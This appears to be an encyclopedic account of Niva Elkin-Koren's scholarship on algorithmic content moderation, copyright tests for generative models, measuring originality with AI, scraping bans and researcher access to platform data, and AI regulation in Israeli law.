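By 2019 Elkin-Koren was describing platforms' removal of content as a case of governance by AI, the use of AI systems to make or apply rules that bind people. She worried that a filter is designed for one goal, such as removing copies of songs, and disregards others, such as fair use. In a talk that October, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Contesting Algorithms*, she argued that traditional legal rights and procedures were inadequate for systems that are opaque and keep changing. In *Contesting algorithms*, Elkin-Koren (2020) proposed to "deliberately introduce friction" by having a second AI system, designed around public values, challenge the platform's system.

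Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023), in *Speech Contestation by Design*, set out the procedure:

1. The platform's system flags an upload for removal.
2. Before removing it, the platform runs the upload through a public system, which judges it by norms that independent bodies such as courts or civil society organisations supply.
3. If the public system agrees, the removal goes ahead. If not, the upload stays up while the two systems' scores, or a human reviewer, settle the conflict.
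4. Both systems learn from the result.

They drew on the adversarial trial, in which each side puts its case before a judge. They also pointed to generative adversarial networks, a machine learning method in which two networks train against each other. The second comparison is loose, because one of those networks has to tell real examples from generated ones, which is a question of fact, while no fact settles whether a joke about a politician goes too far.

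American courts apply the Constitution to a company only when it is performing a public function, not when it is going about its own business. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2020) argued that AI makes the two nearly impossible to distinguish, because platforms use the same data, labels and software to target advertising, recommend posts and remove illegal speech. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, platforms removed health misinformation while following government guidance. When Twitter deleted a post by Rudy Giuliani that endorsed hydroxychloroquine as a remedy, it was hard to tell whether it was making a business decision or enforcing the law.

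They proposed a "separation of functions", in which independent tools, each optimised for public policy, would run on the platform's data and handle law enforcement. Several groups could build competing tools. Unlike the contesting algorithm, which checks a removal the platform has already proposed, separation takes the enforcement decision out of the platform's commercial system.

### A disputed parody

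Suppose a comedian posts a 90-second video that uses the backing track of a four-minute hit and replaces the lyrics with new ones mocking the singer. The platform's filter matches the track to the record label's file and flags the video. Under an ordinary filter, the video comes down and the comedian has to object, which nobody did in the Bar-Ziv sample. With a contesting algorithm, the public system detects that the new lyrics make fun of the song and rates the use as probably fair. The video stays up until a reviewer decides. If the reviewer accepts the parody, the platform's filter should be less likely to flag the next one.

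This depends on the public system having learned to recognize a fair parody. The 55 Israeli rulings that Elkin-Koren studied with Netanel are probably too few to train it, and they predate the Nespresso judgment. *This Video is Unavailable* followed a larger collection, 1,839 music video parodies on YouTube, but such data only show which videos disappeared, without establishing whether they were lawful. The study also found that opaque automated detection made it hard to tell what rights holders themselves had done.

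The two systems could also make the same mistake. If the comedian sings the original words in a ridiculous voice, both may classify the video as a plain copy, and it comes down without a human watching it.

### Objections and adoption

In *Algorithmic Fair Use*, the American law professor Dan Burk questioned automating fair use at all, arguing that software applies legal standards badly and that its limits will come to shape what users expect. For example, comedians who learn which parodies the filter blocks may stop making them. Elkin-Koren and Perel's design partly answers this, because the public system is meant to expose a disagreement, not impose a particular balance of values. This answer works when a person then resolves the disagreement, but not when the platform settles it by comparing scores, which their procedure also allows.

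Elkin-Koren and Perel would let independent bodies decide whose values the public system should apply, and would allow for more than one public system. But someone has to choose those bodies, and a government that did so could influence what stays online without passing a law. Birnhack and Elkin-Koren had warned of something close to this in 2003.

Cost may be the hardest problem. Elkin-Koren and Perel suggest a legal duty to run the check, or incentives to do so. The automated part could be fairly cheap, but human review is not. Five billion requests a year is nearly 14 million a day, so if the systems disagreed about 1% of them, reviewers would face about 137,000 cases daily. A platform could reserve human review for the hardest cases, but then scores would decide the rest.

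No regulator or major platform appears to have adopted a contesting algorithm. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for removals and to handle complaints, but by the time a user complains, the content has usually been removed. A German copyright statute of 2021 comes closer by requiring platforms to leave certain uploads online while a complaint is pending. These uploads must use less than half of a work and combine it with other material. The use must also be very short, or the uploader must mark it as legally permitted. The comedian's 90 seconds would normally qualify if the comedian marked the video as a parody. The statute delays removal, as Elkin-Koren wanted, but through fixed legislative rules rather than a second AI system.

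In *Algorithmic Enclosure*, Frosio still counts the blocking of lawful uses that depend on context among the main failures of copyright filtering, along with opacity and weak remedies. He sees the danger in automation without human-centred governance, not in automation itself.

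## Tel Aviv University: research on AI, copyright and access to data

Elkin-Koren joined Tel Aviv University as a full professor of law in 2020. According to her university profile, she co-directs the Algorithmic Governance Lab and heads the academic side of the Chief Justice Meir Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation. She also sits on the academic management committee of the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science. Her recent articles list her as holder of the Stewart and Judy Colton Chair in Legal Theory and Innovation, which the profile does not mention.

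The Shamgar Center, named after a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, opened in October 2022. It brings legal scholars together with scientists, companies and officials, and has a fellowship program and a privacy clinic. In 2024 the clinic published a report on surveillance cameras in residential areas, and the center ran a competition for technical ways to fight false information. The center also reports that a team led by Elkin-Koren held a workshop for members of the US Congress on using AI systems responsibly. In 2025 she gave a series of interviews on a program on the Israeli television channel Kan 11.

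### A privacy test for copying

She has done much of her research at Tel Aviv with computer scientists. One problem they studied was how to tell whether a generative model, which produces text or images after learning from existing ones, has unlawfully copied a work. An American copyright owner who sues over a model's output has to prove that the model had access to the work and that the output is substantially similar to it. Judges decide similarity case by case, so a developer can't easily check a model in advance.

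Some computer scientists proposed using a test from privacy research to judge whether a model has copied a work. A training method has "differential privacy" if adding or removing any single item in the training data barely changes the probability of any result. By this test, a model hasn't copied a poem if it would have been about as likely to produce the same lines without being trained on the poem.

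In 2023 Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed a looser version called near access-freeness. For each protected work, the developer picks a "safe" model, such as one that never saw the work. The real model passes if, for every output z and every protected work,

p(z) ≤ e^α × q(z)

where p(z) is the probability that the real model produces z, q(z) is the probability that the safe model does, and α sets how much difference the developer tolerates. Suppose the safe model would write out a certain poem once in a billion attempts. If α is 1, the real model may write it at most 2.7 times in a billion. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, it fails.

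In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2024), first circulated in 2023, Elkin-Koren and three colleagues argued that such tests measure the wrong thing. Her co-authors were Uri Hacohen, a legal scholar at Tel Aviv, and the computer scientists Roi Livni and Shay Moran. Livni and Moran had helped to propose the privacy approach in 2020, so they were partly criticising their own idea.

Their main objection is that copyright often allows, and even encourages, people to draw on earlier works. The rap group 2 Live Crew used lyrics and music from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" in a parody, and the US Supreme Court held in 1994 that such a parody can be fair use. A model trained without Orbison's song would almost never produce the parody, so the parody fails the test. The same problem arises with ideas and methods. If only one book in the training data explains a bookkeeping system, a model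 that describes the system fails the test, although anyone may lawfully describe it.

The tests can also miss real copying. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from one photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. If a developer removes the photograph from the training data but leaves in the portraits, the model can still learn Goldsmith's lighting and composition from them and produce an image that infringes her copyright. The model would pass the tests because the safe model, also trained without the photograph, is just as likely to produce that image.

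Elkin-Koren and colleagues concluded that training the safe model for Orbison's song on the song itself, so that it can learn to parody it, fixes the parody problem only if every other safe model is trained on the song too. That would leave little of the original idea. The real model has to stay close to the safe models for all protected works. If the safe model for some other song wasn't trained on Orbison's, it will almost never produce the parody, and the real model then can't produce it either.

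Vyas and his co-authors have a partial answer, because they offered near access-freeness as a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement. A cautious developer may accept losing some lawful parodies in return for safety. That defence answers the Orbison example better than the Warhol one, since a sufficient condition is supposed to keep infringing images out. They had also distinguished near access-freeness from privacy, because it restricts what a model outputs and not what the model has memorised.

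Later research supported the second objection. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), the computer scientist Aloni Cohen proved that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users extract exact copies. He also proved that differential privacy gives a form of protection if the developer first cleans the training data so that at most one item derives from any given work. Including Warhol's 16 portraits in the data would violate that condition. Differential privacy can therefore protect against copying, but someone must first decide which works derive from which, and that is often the legal question in dispute.

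### Measuring how common an expression is

Before an American court compares two works, it sets aside the parts that copyright doesn't protect, including stock elements. In *Acuff-Rose v. Jostens* (1998), for example, a court let a company use the line "You've got to stand for something" from a country song because it had become a cliché. Judges have no systematic way to find out how common a phrase or an image is.

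*Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (2024) suggests using generative models to measure how original the parts of a work are. Hacohen, Adi Haviv, Shahar Sarfaty, Bruria Friedman, Elkin-Koren, Livni and Amit Bermano, all at Tel Aviv, wrote the paper. Their method relies on models' tendency to repeat whatever was frequent in their training data, which engineers usually see as a defect. If someone hides part of a work and the model readily restores it, that part is probably common and deserves little protection. If the model puts something else there, the part is more likely to be original.

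They first showed the bias in a simple case. They trained an image model from scratch on 10,000 pictures that contained either 2 or 10 circles, then had it generate 1,000 new ones. Some of the new pictures contained other numbers of circles, but the model favoured 2 and 10.

They then tried existing models on more realistic material:

| What they removed | What the model put there |
|---|---|
| The dog from a photograph of a dog on a bench | An empty bench |
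| The apple in front of the face in Magritte's *The Son of Man* | A man's face |
| The last word of "put words in someone's mouth" | "mouth" (probability 0.74) |
| The last word of "play it by ear" | "yourself" (probability 0.37) |

Hacohen and colleagues read these results as consistent with copyright law, which doesn't protect ordinary benches, faces or idioms. The Magritte result is the most persuasive because the model drew mostly men's faces even when given the painting's title, so it treated the apple as the unusual element, as most viewers would.

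The last row shows a problem with the method. "Play it by ear" is as much a cliché as "put words in someone's mouth", but the model failed to complete it, so the measure would wrongly rate an old idiom as original. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a stronger one would probably complete the phrase correctly. But a stronger model might more often make the opposite mistake of rating original expression as unoriginal. Any model trained on internet text will complete "E.T. phone" with "home" because people quote the line so often, although a court might protect it as the heart of the film. Hacohen and colleagues would remove duplicates and pirated copies from the training data, but most people quote the line lawfully, so many of those quotations would probably remain.

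They present the score as evidence for a judge to weigh, which makes occasional errors easier to accept. However, they did not compare scores with the outcomes of decided cases, and a court would want to see that comparison before relying on the method.

The American rulings of 2025 mostly concerned training, not outputs. In June, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Two days later, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. In October, a New York judge let authors sue OpenAI over outputs that summarised George R. R. Martin's novels and outlined a sequel. A measure of this kind could help in such a dispute, which depends on separating Martin's own expression from the stock elements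 of fantasy.

In November 2025 a Munich court went further against developers, holding that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of the lyrics of nine songs because the models had memorised them. At least in Munich, then, a model can infringe by what it stores as well as by what it produces. Hacohen and colleagues had warned against equating memorisation with infringement, since a model may have memorised material that is common to a whole genre. The ruling leaves room for that point, because song lyrics are specific expression.

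They had also suggested that the US Copyright Office register highly original works made by AI. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the author must be human, so a high originality score wouldn't qualify a work made by a machine alone for registration.

### Contracts that forbid scraping

Even if copyright law allows a developer or scientist to copy something, a website's terms may forbid it. LinkedIn and Facebook ban "scraping", the automated collection of data from web pages, even for pages anyone can read. In *Back to the Future*, Elkin-Koren (2024) treated these bans as a new case of private ordering, open to the objections she had raised against software licences in the 1990s.

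The bans have affected critics and researchers as well as competitors. Facebook blocked a tool that the news organisation ProPublica used to monitor political advertising. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for collecting posts to study hate speech. In 2024 a judge rejected the claim and found that X had sued to punish the group for criticising it. A doctoral student who couldn't afford to fight such a case would probably choose another topic.

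In the United States, a scraper can argue that federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", the contract. Courts first ask whether copyright law covers that kind of material, and then whether the right claimed under the contract is equivalent to a copyright owner's. The court in *ProCD* rejected the preemption argument in 1996 because a contract binds only those who agree to it. In 2022 another appeals court accepted it in a dispute between Genius, a song lyrics website, and Google. Genius didn't own the lyrics, but it accused Google of breaking its terms by copying its transcriptions. The court held that this contract claim was equivalent to a copyright claim. Most courts have followed *ProCD*.

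The test is harder to apply to raw data than to lyrics, because raw data are facts. Elkin-Koren answered that copyright law excludes facts on purpose, so that others can build on them, and that a contract restricting their use defeats that purpose. She followed the American copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, who would have courts leave negotiated agreements alone but override mass-market terms that interfere with free speech, innovation or the public domain.

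This argument helps AI companies too. Elkin-Koren wrote that platforms' terms should not decide whether developers may train models on unprotected data. *Putting GenAI on Notice*, an essay in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, disagrees. It argues that if a site's terms forbid scraping and a bot copies the page that contains them, the bot's operator has notice of the terms and a court should enforce them. The essay would still exempt non-profit scientific research, so the disagreement is mainly about companies.

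### Access for researchers

*Unlocking Platform Data for Research* (2025), by Perel, Elkin-Koren and Ohad Somech, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, applied the argument to scientists. The article combines preemption with two other ideas from private law.

Suppose a university team wants to collect 200,000 public posts to see whether complaints about fever predict flu outbreaks. If the platform sues for breach of contract, the team can argue preemption and can also ask the court to read the ban narrowly. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), for example, a judge held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not cover a company that collected public data without logging in. If the platform has put up a technical barrier, the team could ask the court to order its removal under nuisance, the area of law normally used against a neighbour's noise or smoke.

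The nuisance argument is the boldest because it would require a platform to change its system for the benefit of outsiders. The other two arguments only protect the research team after it has collected the posts. Perel and colleagues accept that none of the three gives researchers a positive right to the data, and they call for legislation like the European Union's.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data, but compliance has been poor. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) describes structural shortcomings in platforms' compliance and notes that nobody had systematically compared the data researchers receive with what users see. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers. European researchers can complain to a regulator,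 while an American team has to wait to be sued or bring an expensive case itself.

Perel, Somech and Elkin-Koren studied how platforms restrict data in practice by examining the terms of use of 279 platforms. Their paper appeared in *Big Data & Society* in January 2026. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Data enclosure by digital platforms* (2026), they found that privacy regulation had helped platforms close off publicly available data. The terms limited what outsiders could collect but expanded the platforms' own freedom to use the data and share them with partners. For example, flu researchers might be unable to collect posts that a platform can share with an advertiser.

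A survey of contracts is good evidence of the rights platforms claim, but it can't show how often platforms enforce those rights. It is also hard to know what the terms would have said without privacy law, since a platform that sells data has a commercial reason to restrict outsiders' access to it even without that law.

Privacy can still be a good reason to restrict scraping. *The Great Scrape*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that scraping conflicts with basic principles of privacy law, because people who post something publicly haven't agreed to every later use of it. It too opposes a complete ban, which would hurt search engines, researchers and journalists. The findings about the 279 platforms suggest that a rule restricting only outsiders' scraping does little for users' privacy if the platform can keep sharing the same posts.

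In July 2025 Elkin-Koren and Perel held a workshop in Amsterdam on what ethical scraping would look like. Infojustice reports that participants examined the methods of Bright Data, the company in the Meta case, for legal weaknesses. Bright Data earns its money by scraping, so it had a financial interest in the workshop's conclusions. The participants suggested standard licences for research access and some form of payment to authors. They also wanted to separate the question of who may obtain data from what they may do with it. In the flu example, a law could let the team collect the posts but forbid it to identify the people who wrote them.

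### AI in Israeli law

In 2025 Elkin-Koren and Perel edited a Hebrew volume on AI in Israeli law, which Tel Aviv University lists as volume 8 of the series *Law, Society and Culture*. The introduction, by Elkin-Koren and Perel, divides the challenges that AI poses to law into four kinds:

1. **Adapting existing rules.** Courts and lawmakers have to decide how rules from an earlier period apply to AI. Patent law, for instance, assumes a human inventor.
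2. **Supervising decisions made with AI.** Courts can question an official about a decision, but an AI system works by statistical inference, is often opaque and keeps changing.
3. **Regulating AI.** Governments have to limit risks such as discrimination and manipulation before they know how the technology will develop.
4. **Governance by AI.** Some systems already make legal decisions in place of people, which raises the question of what law is and which institutions it needs.

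The categories overlap, as the editors acknowledge. If a driverless car injures a pedestrian, a court has to adapt existing rules to decide who pays when nobody was driving. It may also have to find out what data the car used and whether they were biased, which is a matter of supervision.

The introduction points out that strict regulation can discourage investment but weak regulation can discourage use. Elkin-Koren had studied an example with Mickey Zar in an article on Covid-19 contact-tracing apps, which some people avoided because they worried about privacy.

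According to the introduction, Israel, unlike the European Union, had not passed a dedicated AI statute. Because the technology was changing so fast, clarifying and developing the law seemed to have been left to the courts. Israeli judges have done this before. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that sharing another person's defamatory post counts as "publication" under a 1965 law. But a court can rule only when someone brings a case, and Israelis had been sharing posts for years before that decision.

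The government has filled some of the gaps without legislation. In December 2022 the Ministry of Justice published an opinion that training a model on copyrighted works is likely to be fair use under Israeli law. The opinion gives developers some reassurance, but a court could still disagree.

In June 2026 Elkin-Koren published a piece with Amit Ashkenazi and Issachar Rosen-Zvi on whether election propaganda made with AI must carry a label, a question that concerned Israel's Central Elections Committee. The Shamgar Center announced on July 30 that a law regulating AI in election propaganda had come into force.
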